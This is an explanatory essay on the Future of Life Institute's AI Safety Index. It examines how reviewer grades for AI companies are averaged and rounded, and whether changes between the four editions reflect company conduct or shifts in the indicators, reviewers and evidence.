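# Why company grades change between editions of the FLI AI Safety Index

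## The AI Safety Index and its four editions

The AI Safety Index grades companies that build advanced artificial intelligence on how they handle the risks of their technology. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, has published four editions: December 2024, Summer 2025 (July), Winter 2025 (December) and Summer 2026 (July). For each edition, a panel of outside experts read a file of evidence about every company and gave it letter grades from A+ to F. The companies include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. None has earned an overall grade above C+. Several grades have changed between editions, and some have risen and then fallen. It is hard to tell from the grades alone whether such a change reflects something the company did.

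### Who publishes the Index, and why

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its goal as reducing large-scale risks and steering transformative technologies toward benefiting humanity, with a particular focus on AI, in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the full report on the first edition. FLI also campaigns, and its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models drew 30,000 signatories, according to TIME. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads FLI, called legally binding safety standards "the only solution" on the Summer 2025 web page for the second edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025). When the fourth edition came out, he said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

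FLI wants the Index to inform people and put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition's short scorecard, lists one aim as helping the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. By Summer 2025, FLI was also writing about strengthening companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly and closing the gap between what they promise and what they do.

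FLI's advocacy matters to anyone reading the grades because FLI also designs the index. Its staff choose the topics, gather the evidence and invite the reviewers. Since Winter 2025, one topic has been whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. However, only the reviewers assign grades, and FLI says it picks them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A slant in the design is less of a concern for comparisons between editions if it stays constant, because it would push a company's grade the same way each time and largely cancel out. A slant that changed between editions could still distort the comparison.

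### One grading round

The Summer 2026 edition is a convenient example because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives dates for most of the steps.

FLI first chose the indicators, which are the topics on which it collects facts about each company. One example is bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws in a system. For this edition, FLI kept the previous edition's 35 indicators and added two. It then chose the companies based on how their models ranked on the Arena leaderboard on April 11, 2026, and whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

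FLI's staff then gathered evidence from public material: system cards (technical documents that companies publish about a model), research papers, policy documents, interviews with company leaders, benchmark results and press reports. On April 20 they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that firms seldom disclose, and five of the nine replied. Evidence that appeared after the June 3 cut-off did not count.

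FLI arranged this material into grading sheets, with indicators grouped into six domains. For each indicator, the sheets explain what it covers, why FLI included it, and what FLI found on each company. They also describe what each letter grade should mean. In the first edition's sheets, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged in assessing risk at all. FLI asks reviewers to use this as an absolute scale and not to rank the companies against each other. The December 2024 sheets slightly encouraged ranking, however, because FLI had colored some cells to mark the best and worst company on an indicator.

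The sheets went to the seven reviewers on June 3. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade in every domain they marked, and could add a brief justification and recommendations. They do not grade the indicators themselves. FLI assigns reviewers the domains that suit their expertise, so not every reviewer marks every domain. In the first edition, at least four reviewers graded each domain, and they could also draw on their own knowledge beyond what was in the sheets.

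The arithmetic is simple. Each letter has a number, 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' numbers in a domain to get the company's domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get its overall score. Anthropic's domain scores in December 2024, as Future of Life Institute published them, give

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13,

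which matches the overall score on the scorecard. The sum does not come out exactly for everyone. Meta's six domain scores average 0.67 against a published 0.65, and those of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI average just over 1.12 against a published 1.11. These are tiny gaps, though slightly larger than rounding alone would produce.

Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. The Future of Life Institute says that reviewers can weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and that their individual grades remain confidential "to ensure candid assessment".

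Flexible weighting lets reviewers use their expertise, since they may know that one piece of evidence matters far more than the rest. Confidentiality makes it easier for them to give a famous company an F. But both choices make editions harder to compare. If a company drops from C+ to C in one domain, readers can't tell which indicator lowered the grade, because indicators aren't graded. They also can't tell whether all the reviewers became a little harsher or one became much harsher. FLI publishes extracts from the reviewers' comments, which help, but these rarely come with a name and never with a number. In the full Summer 2025 report, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), FLI warns that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies".

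FLI can also make its own decisions after reviewers submit their marks. In the December 2024 instructions, FLI told reviewers that leading and larger companies should meet a higher standard, so it would add a third of a grade step to the averages of two smaller companies, Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI. FLI later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reports that this did not change the ranking. Still, reviewers who expected the bonus may have marked those two companies a little more strictly.

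### The six domains

The domains have kept nearly the same names throughout, while their contents have changed more. In Summer 2026 they covered the following ground.

- Risk Assessment: the tests that a company has actually run on its current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and the access it gives outsiders to test them.
- Current Harms: how the models perform on public safety benchmarks, how well the company protects safeguards and user privacy, its record of safety incidents, and military use of its systems.
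- Safety Frameworks: the documents in which a company sets out which severe risks it watches for, what level of risk would trigger a response, and who is responsible.
- Existential Safety: strategy and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability: whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and how it treats employees who raise concerns.
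- Information Sharing: what the company discloses about its models and about serious incidents, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and how it engages with proposed safety laws.

The first edition used the names Existential Safety Strategy and Transparency & Communication for what are now Existential Safety and Information Sharing.

### Overall grades so far

The table shows each company's overall letter grade and score in every edition. The December 2024 column follows the Future of Life Institute's original scorecard, and the Winter 2025 column follows that edition's web page, *AI Safety Index* (2025). "New" marks the first appearance of a company that was not in the first edition.

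| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in the first two editions) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
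| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37), new | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98), new | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33), new |

FLI added DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in Summer 2025 because of its advances in efficient training and its growing influence in China. It added Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, in Winter 2025 and the French company Mistral in Summer 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose the companies for the Summer 2026 edition, but FLI kept it for that one additional edition in recognition of its continued research.

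The Summer 2026 report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in the running text, with a score of 2.28, but as a C in the scorecard. The C must be right, since a C+ begins at 2.3 and the scorecard also marks OpenAI as having fallen.

As of December 2, 2026, FLI's home page still listed Summer 2026 as the current edition. A fifth edition may come out soon, since FLI calls the Index biannual and both earlier winter editions came out in December.

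### Comparing one edition with another

FLI did not at first present the Index as a way to track companies over time. In December 2024 it invited suggestions for changing the indicators and noted that future editions might cover different companies. The Summer 2025 report described the Index as a tool for tracking corporate behavior, but it also advertised "updated and improved indicators", and changing the indicators makes tracking harder. FLI made the claim more definite in Summer 2026, writing that it was holding the indicators "largely stable across iterations" and that the report therefore tracks how each company's practices evolve, "making both genuine progress and persistent gaps visible".

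The scorecard gained a row to match, labeled "Grade Trend (Winter 25)". It shows each company's overall letter grade from the previous edition below the new one, with an arrow if the letter has changed. Meta has an up arrow, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have down arrows. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have no arrow, and Mistral, which is new to the index, has "N/A". Because the arrows show changes in letter grade rather than score, OpenAI has one after its score fell by 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud has none after a fall of 0.11.

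FLI's claim is strongest for the two editions that this row compares, since 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. It is much weaker for the series as a whole, which began with 42 indicators and dropped to 33 in the second edition. A comparison also needs more than a stable list of indicators, because the reviewers, the evidence they see, and the weight they give to each part of it can change while the list stays the same. FLI concedes some of this in the limitations section of the same report, which describes "an inherent tension" between letting experts weigh indicators at their discretion and keeping the grading consistent.

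A company's grade can change between editions for two reasons. A conduct change is a change in what the company does, as when Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025. A measurement change is a change in the indicators, reviewers, evidence or rounding, which can change a grade even when the company has done nothing differently. For example, a company that keeps the same privacy policy can lose marks because a new reviewer cares more about privacy.

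Conduct here includes what a company chooses to disclose. FLI works mainly from public information and admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. If a company has run the same safety tests for years and now publishes them for the first time, its conduct has changed and it may well earn a better grade, even though its models are no safer.

Changes in a company's conduct and changes in the index's method tend to occur together. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 in Summer 2025 to 1.02 in Winter 2025, and its biggest gain was in Information Sharing, where its grade rose from F to C-. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of frontier AI and that the company had contributed to setting standards for them. But FLI had also expanded the Information Sharing domain from six indicators to ten. In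 the summer it had conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, and the Winter 2025 edition included a section on China's regulatory context. Any of these changes could have helped raise DeepSeek's grade, and readers cannot tell from the published grades how much each contributed. In Summer 2026 FLI kept the same ten indicators in the domain, and DeepSeek's grade fell to D-.

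## What a change in letter, rank or gap amounts to in points

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 points and DeepSeek's fell by 0.55, but FLI marked both with the same down arrow. Letters, ranks and talk of gaps can also mislead readers about the size of a change, so readers should check how much a grade changed before asking why.

### From score to letter

In full, the scale, which FLI takes from American universities, is:

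| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

An average of several reviewers' marks usually falls between two of these values, so FLI needs a rule for choosing the letter. It appears to round down. The first edition is the best place to check this because it gives a score beside every letter, six for the companies overall and 36 for their domains. In all 42 cases, the letter is the highest one whose value the score reaches. Anthropic's 2.67 for Risk Assessment became a C+, though it was 0.03 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 1.68 for Current Harms became a D+, though it was 0.02 short of a C-. Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised 17 of the 42 grades. The overall letters on the scorecards of the three later editions all fit the same rule.

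FLI applies the rule consistently, so the rule alone does not change grades between editions, but it does affect some of the Index's best-known results. Anthropic's last three overall scores, 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, are all closer to a B- than to a C+. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have held a B- since Summer 2025, and it would no longer be true that no company has ever risen above a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D- in Summer 2026, and only Mistral would have failed.

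An F also spans a wider range than any other grade, from 0 up to 0.7, while the bands for the other letters are 0.3 or 0.4 points wide. In Summer 2026, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) both received an F despite being 0.32 points apart. The wide band also means that a reviewer choosing between a D- and an F is choosing between scores 0.7 points apart, roughly twice the difference between any other two neighboring letters. The scores of the weakest companies are therefore especially sensitive to single decisions.

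The later scorecards give only letters for the domains. Averaging those letters gives a figure lower than the overall score, because FLI rounds each domain score down to a letter. Z.ai's six domain letters in Summer 2026 average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88. In all 17 company results from the last two editions, the published score is between 0.06 and 0.31 points higher than the average of the letters.

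FLI's web pages explain the grading scale less fully than its PDF reports. The PDF report on the latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), refers to the scale with pluses and minuses. The web page for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), lists only five values, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, beside a scorecard that uses pluses and minuses. The Summer 2026 web page repeats the short list. The two versions of the scale don't contradict each other, but readers can't tell from the short one why 2.31 is a C+ and 2.28 is a C.

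### OpenAI's 0.03 points

OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025 and 2.28 in Summer 2026. The boundary for a C+ is 2.30, so its grade fell from a C+ to a C. A sentence in the report's text still gives OpenAI a C+, and rounding can't explain this. Any ordinary rounding that turned 2.28 into a C+ would also have turned Anthropic's 2.66 into a B-, but the same sentence gives Anthropic a C+.

To get a sense of how small 0.03 points is, suppose that *n* reviewers mark a domain and one of them changes a company's mark by a full letter, say from a B to a C. That is one point on the scale. The domain score moves by 1/*n*, and the overall score by a sixth of that:

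change in overall score = 1 / (6*n*)

With seven reviewers, the size of the whole Summer 2026 panel, this comes to 1/42, or about 0.024 points. With four, the fewest that marked any domain in the first edition, it is 1/24, or about 0.042. Most domains in Summer 2026 probably had between four and seven reviewers.

OpenAI's fall was therefore about as large as the effect of one reviewer changing one domain grade by a full letter. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain, its score would have been about 2.30, right at the boundary between C and C+. With four reviewers, the same change would have raised it to 2.32, a C+. The C+ in the previous edition was no more secure. If one of that edition's eight reviewers had graded one domain a full letter lower, OpenAI would have scored 2.29, a C.

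Five of OpenAI's six domain letters changed between the two editions. Risk Assessment fell from B to C+, Governance & Accountability from C+ to C, and Information Sharing from B to B-, while Current Harms rose from C- to C and Existential Safety from D to D+. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Anthropic's overall score moved by only 0.01, even though all six of its domain letters changed, four upward and two downward. For both companies, the domain grades show much more than the overall grade about what reviewers thought had improved or got worse.

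### Which changes are large

The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the other companies' changes. The last two columns of the table show how many full-letter changes, each by one reviewer in one domain, would add up to the change in a company's overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Arrow | Full-letter changes if 4 mark each domain | If 7 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
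| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | none | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | down | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | none | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | none | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | up | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | down | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | down | 12.5 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | down | 13.2 | 23.1 |

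The yardstick measures only the size of a change, not its cause. A change worth ten full-letter marks is too big to come from one reviewer's arbitrary marking in one domain, but it could still come from a panel that had become stricter as a whole. If every reviewer marks a company one letter lower in one domain, its overall score falls by 0.17, however many reviewers there are.

Google DeepMind lost more than twice as many points as OpenAI but got no arrow, because it started further above a boundary. It finished 0.01 above the next boundary down. If one of four reviewers had given it a C- instead of a C in a single domain, its overall grade would also have been a C-. Anthropic's scores of 2.67 and 2.66 were 0.03 and 0.04 short of a B-. With four reviewers to a domain, one mark a full letter higher would have been about enough for a B- in either edition. In Winter 2025, DeepSeek (1.02) got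 a D and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) got a D-, because their scores, 0.04 apart, fell on either side of the 1.0 boundary.

Despite these cases, letters have so far been a fairly good guide to the size of a change. Companies have appeared in two consecutive editions 21 times, and their overall letter changed in 15 of those cases. In those 15, the score moved by at least 0.21, except for OpenAI's change of 0.03. In the other six, it never moved by more than 0.11. This is partly luck, because the band for a C+ is 0.4 points wide. A company could fall from 2.69 to 2.30 and keep its letter, or fall from 2.30 to 2.29 and lose it.

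### Changes of rank

FLI lists "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" among the key findings of the Summer 2026 edition, citing Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Their scores moved in the same directions, with Meta gaining 0.22 points and xAI losing 0.52, but the ranks are still weak support for the finding. Later sections cover the reasons for the score changes, which include changes in the evidence.

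In Winter 2025 the places from fourth to sixth were close to a tie, with xAI on 1.17, Z.ai on 1.12 and Meta on 1.10. Meta was only 0.07 points behind xAI, two places above it, which is less than two full-letter marks if four reviewers grade each domain. Meta then rose to 1.32 and fourth place, while Z.ai fell to 0.88 and xAI to 0.65. Meta would still have come fourth if its score had stayed the same, or even if it had lost 0.21 points. Its gain would also have been enough if its rivals' scores had stayed the same, because 1.32 is higher than all three winter scores. The new rank alone therefore doesn't show whether Meta got better, its rivals got worse, or both.

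Meta fell from fifth to sixth between Summer and Winter 2025 even though its score rose from 1.06 to 1.10, because Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12. One of the two places Meta gained in 2026 was the one it had lost in Winter 2025.

Similarly, Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI in Summer 2025 even though its score rose from 1.55 to 1.76 and its letter from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's score rose by 0.78, which moved it from third place to second. FLI's press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), led with the change of rank, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that Google DeepMind had become less careful. Hardin explains the change partly by things OpenAI did, such as publishing its whistleblowing policy and giving FLI information for the Index.

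A company's rank also depends on which other companies are graded. Z.ai scored 1.11 in December 2024 and came fourth of six, then scored 1.12 in Winter 2025 and came fifth of eight.

### Whether the top performers widened the gap

FLI has also made claims about groups of companies. Its Winter 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), has a headline ending "as Top Performers Widen the Gap" and describes a "clear and growing divide" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and the other five companies on the other. On the Winter 2025 web page, FLI wrote more cautiously that a clear divide "persists".

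The obvious way to measure the gap between the top three companies and the rest is to compare their average scores. Alibaba Cloud was new in Winter 2025, so a fair comparison uses only the seven companies in both editions. The Summer 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

Summer 2025: (2.64 + 2.10 + 1.76) / 3 - (1.23 + 1.06 + 0.62 + 0.37) / 4 = 1.35

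Winter 2025: (2.67 + 2.31 + 2.08) / 3 - (1.17 + 1.12 + 1.10 + 1.02) / 4 = 1.25

By this measure, the gap narrowed by about 0.1 points. The top three companies improved by an average of 0.19 points, while the other four improved by 0.28. Including Alibaba Cloud in the lower group for Winter 2025 gives a gap of 1.28, still smaller than in the summer edition.

The headline could have meant something else, though, and some of the other readings are kinder to it.

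| Gap in points | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of top three minus average of other four | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| The same, leaving out DeepSeek | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Third place minus fourth place | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Highest minus lowest of the seven companies | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.19 |

The distance between third and fourth place grew from 0.53 to 0.91 points in Winter 2025, as Google DeepMind pulled away from xAI. "Widen the gap" is a natural way to describe the larger space this left below the top three companies on the scorecard. The second row also shows that the gap between the averages narrowed only because DeepSeek's score rose sharply. Without that rise, the gap would have grown very slightly.

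Cumming may also have been thinking of the whole year. Among the six companies in the first edition, the gap between the same top three and the other three was 0.83 points in December 2024, 1.20 in Summer 2025 and 1.22 in Winter 2025. Nearly all of the widening had happened by the summer, when the Future of Life Institute already reported that "the gap between firms is widening".

The headline may instead refer to particular domains, since Cumming places the gulf in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Only letter grades are available for these, so the comparison is rough. If each letter counts at its boundary value, the gap between the top three and the other four grew from about 1.1 to 1.5 points in Safety Frameworks, stayed at about 1.7 in Risk Assessment, and shrank from about 2.2 to 1.4 in Information Sharing. The gap in Information Sharing shrank whatever the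 exact scores behind the letters were, perhaps partly because FLI had added four indicators to that domain.

The headline is defensible on some measures but wrong on what is probably the most natural one, and the release does not specify a measure. Going by the averages, the divide was widest in Summer 2026, when FLI's key findings included no claim that it had grown. The top three hadn't pulled ahead then either. Their average slipped by 0.04 points, while the average of the other four fell by 0.27 to 0.83, almost the same as the 0.82 of a year earlier.

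### How the press reported the grades

News coverage has mostly reported letters and ranks. Tom's Guide, for example, titled its article on the first edition *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta had scored 0.65, 0.05 below the boundary for a D-, and xAI had scored 0.75, 0.05 above it. But the article also reprinted FLI's table with the scores and noted that xAI wasn't far from Meta.

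A year later, the Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed the five lower companies "in order" as xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said they had all received Ds or a D-, but gave no scores. The order was correct, but only 0.19 points separated xAI from Alibaba. Without the scores, readers could not know that the five were nearly tied, so they had no reason to be wary when two of them moved several ranks in the next edition.

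In July 2026, Axios reported, again without scores, that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI moved only one place more than Meta, but its score fell by more than twice as much as Meta's rose. Axios also correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C, which made them look level even though OpenAI was 0.27 points ahead and only 0.02 short of a C+.

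The press headlines that the Future of Life Institute lists on its web page for the Summer 2026 edition focus on the absence of any grade above a C+ or on companies' retreat from earlier safety pledges. None of them announces that a particular company's grade rose or fell. The letters and arrows might have led the press to make misleading comparisons between editions, but judging by these headlines, it has relied on such comparisons less than FLI's own press releases have. Some outlets also print the scores. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gave 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and readers who compared those figures with December's could see that all three had barely changed.

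## Changes in the indicators and how they are grouped

Reviewers give one grade for a whole domain, so a company's grade can change because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has altered what the domain covers. FLI has changed its list of indicators for every new edition. The largest change was the first, from 42 indicators in December 2024 to 33 in Summer 2025, which FLI called an "improved set". The list then grew to 35 in Winter 2025 and 37 in Summer 2026.

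The index has kept the same six domains throughout, with only two name changes. All other changes are within or between domains.

| Domain | Indicators in all three later editions | Added or removed | Number in Summer 2025, Winter 2025, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Dangerous-capability tests; how testers draw out a model's abilities; human uplift trials (experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm); independent review; external testing before release; bug bounties | None | 6, 6, 6 |
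| Current Harms | HELM Safety, HELM AIR and TrustLLM benchmarks; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy | Winter 2025: Gray Swan and Cisco tests out, Center for AI Safety benchmarks in. Summer 2026: safety incidents and military use in | 8, 7, 9 |
| Safety Frameworks | Risk identification; risk analysis; risk treatment; risk governance | None | 4, 4, 4 |
| Existential Safety | Strategy; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for outside research | None | 4, 4, 4 |
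| Governance & Accountability | Company structure; whistleblowing policy transparency; whistleblowing policy quality; reporting culture and track record | Winter 2025: lobbying out | 5, 4, 4 |
| Information Sharing | System prompts; behavior specifications; G7 reporting; FLI survey; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks | Winter 2025: lobbying, EU Code of Practice, Seoul commitments and Superintelligence Statement in | 6, 10, 10 |

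For the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it had kept 32 of the 34 indicators from the summer edition, but that edition had 33, and FLI kept 31 of them.

FLI cut the index from 42 indicators to 33 between December 2024 and Summer 2025, which makes the first edition a poor baseline. Over that period, Anthropic's score rose from 2.42 to 3.7 in Governance & Accountability and from 1.63 to 3.7 in Information Sharing. Without those two increases, its overall score would have fallen slightly. Because the indicators also changed, the scores alone can't be used to determine how much of the increase came from changes at Anthropic.

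Between Summer and Winter 2025, FLI revised the indicator list in three domains and kept it the same in three others, which allows a rough test of whether the list affects grades. For the seven companies graded in both editions, 17 of the 21 letter grades in the revised domains changed, 11 of them downward. In the other three domains, 12 of the 21 grades changed, all upward. A panel that had become uniformly stricter or more lenient would not produce this split, but different reviewers grade different domains, so strictness may have shifted in only some of them. The companies may also have improved most in the areas where FLI kept the list the same, such as testing and safety frameworks.

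In Summer 2026, FLI changed the list of indicators only in Current Harms, where six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a different letter grade. In the other five domains, 29 of 40 letter grades changed, which is almost the same proportion. Changes in the list are therefore a plausible cause of many grade changes in Winter 2025 and of far fewer in Summer 2026.

### How a change in the list moves a grade

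A new topic can enter a domain, an old one can leave, or a topic can move from one domain to another. The effect on a company depends on how well it does on that topic compared with the rest of the domain. Suppose a reviewer would have given a company the mark *m*, and then gives weight *w* to a new topic on which the company deserves the mark *x*:

new mark = *m* + *w*(*x* - *m*)

Adding a topic raises the mark if *x* is higher than *m* and lowers it if *x* is lower. Removing a topic has the opposite effect. Moving a topic removes it from one domain and adds it to another, and the two effects need not cancel.

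Reviewers choose *w* privately, so nobody can calculate the effect of a new indicator from the number of indicators. For example, when FLI added two topics to the seven in Current Harms, a company on 2.43 that failed both would have dropped to 1.89 if a reviewer weighted all nine equally, or to about 1.2 if the reviewer gave the two new topics half the total weight. It would have stayed at 2.43 if the reviewer ignored them.

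Equal weights are still useful for a plausibility check. If a company would need an A+ on every new topic to explain its rise, the new topics probably aren't the main reason for it. The calculations below assume equal weights and no change in the company's marks on the other indicators.

### Lobbying and Anthropic's fall from A- to B-

In the Summer 2025 edition, Governance & Accountability had one indicator on lobbying, one on company structure and three on whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers treated lobbying as a significant factor. The reviewers credited Anthropic with partly endorsing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and with opposing federal preemption of state AI rules. They marked down OpenAI and Meta for lobbying against safety laws.

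In Winter 2025, FLI moved this topic to Information Sharing and renamed it "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". It explained its other additions and removals in that edition's section on choosing indicators but did not mention the move.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Reviewers' view of its lobbying in Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- (3.70) | B- | B | Favorable |
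| OpenAI | C- (1.70) | C+ | C | Unfavorable |
| Meta | D- (0.85) | D | D+ | Unfavorable |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.35) | D | F | None reported |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.35) | D | F | None reported |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D+ | D- | – |

Removing lobbying from the domain should lower the grades of companies with a good record on it and raise those of companies with a bad one. All five companies' grades moved in the expected direction. Anthropic's grade fell, while OpenAI's and Meta's rose. Google DeepMind, which reviewers had also marked down for lobbying, saw its grade rise, and the grade of xAI, whose chief executive Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, fell. If each grade had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five would have moved as expected one time in 32.

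However, the move is probably too small to explain all of Anthropic's fall. Even if reviewers thought its lobbying record deserved an A+, removing that mark would lower its score only from 3.70 to 3.55 with equal weights, which is still a B+. The move alone could produce a B- only if reviewers had given lobbying more than half the weight in the domain. That is hard to believe, since they also singled out Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to reduce the influence of short-term profit.

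For OpenAI and Meta, the move could explain the whole change. If reviewers had given Meta an F for lobbying, removing that indicator would raise its score from 0.85 to 1.06, the D it received. On the same assumption, OpenAI's score would rise from 1.70 to 2.13, and it would reach a C+ if lobbying had carried just over a quarter of the weight. The remaining indicators also suited OpenAI, because three of the four were about whistleblowing and in Summer 2025 it was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy.

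FLI's published reasons give some support to the idea that OpenAI's conduct changed. Reviewers criticized its new structure but considered a public benefit corporation better than a purely for-profit company. By contrast, FLI credited Anthropic with better governance that winter because it had shared more about its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it soon. Among its key findings, FLI listed two ways in which Anthropic had got worse, but these were the lack of a human uplift trial and a new default of training on users' conversations, which belong to other domains. Some of the fall therefore probably came from changes in how reviewers marked.

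Reviewers may still have counted lobbying under Governance & Accountability after FLI removed the indicator from that domain. FLI's description of the domain in the Winter 2025 report still refers to companies' "public and legislative messaging", so a reviewer who followed it could have counted lobbying in both domains.

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions got a new letter in Summer 2026, but FLI kept the same four indicators, so the list can't explain those changes. Anthropic's rise to a B fits a change in conduct, since it had by then published its promised whistleblowing policy. Meta rose to a D+ after sharing details of its policy, although reviewers criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company. OpenAI's drop to a C is consistent with the reviewers' complaint that its record didn't match its policy.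 They cited an employee's alleged firing.

The Future of Life Institute reported no new misconduct in this domain at Z.ai or DeepSeek, which both fell from a D to an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. For Alibaba Cloud, which fell from a D+ to a D-, reviewers cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower.

### Information Sharing grows from six indicators to ten

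FLI added the lobbying indicator and three new ones to Information Sharing. The new indicators track whether a company has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The number of indicators on voluntary cooperation rose from two out of six to five out of ten.

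The Seoul indicator is an example of a measurement change that can look like progress. Z.ai joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, so reviewers in Winter 2025 could give it credit for a step it had taken more than a year earlier. They could also have counted the commitments against the company, because it had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and still hadn't.

The last column of the next table shows the average mark a company would have needed on the four added indicators if those indicators alone explained its Winter 2025 grade.

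| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Average needed on the four additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- (3.7) | A- | 3.70 or more |
| OpenAI | B (3.0) | B | 3.00 to 3.75 |
| Google DeepMind | B (3.0) | C | 0.50 to 1.25 |
| xAI | C+ (2.3) | C | 1.55 to 2.30 |
| Meta | D (1.0) | D- | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| Z.ai | D (1.0) | C- | 2.75 to 3.50 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | C- | 4.25 or more |

Meta's drop from a D to a D- fits the new list of indicators well. FLI advised Meta to sign the EU code and take part in international voluntary standards, and reviewers had already criticized its lobbying. Low marks on the added indicators would be enough to cause the drop.

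The added indicators don't explain DeepSeek's rise. It would have needed nearly an A+ on every one, but FLI was urging it, too, to sign the EU code and join voluntary efforts abroad. The longer list probably held its grade down. Likelier causes are those already mentioned, such as its employees' greater openness about risks and the new briefing on Chinese regulation. Reviewers praised China's binding rules on incident reporting, which was already one of the six older indicators.

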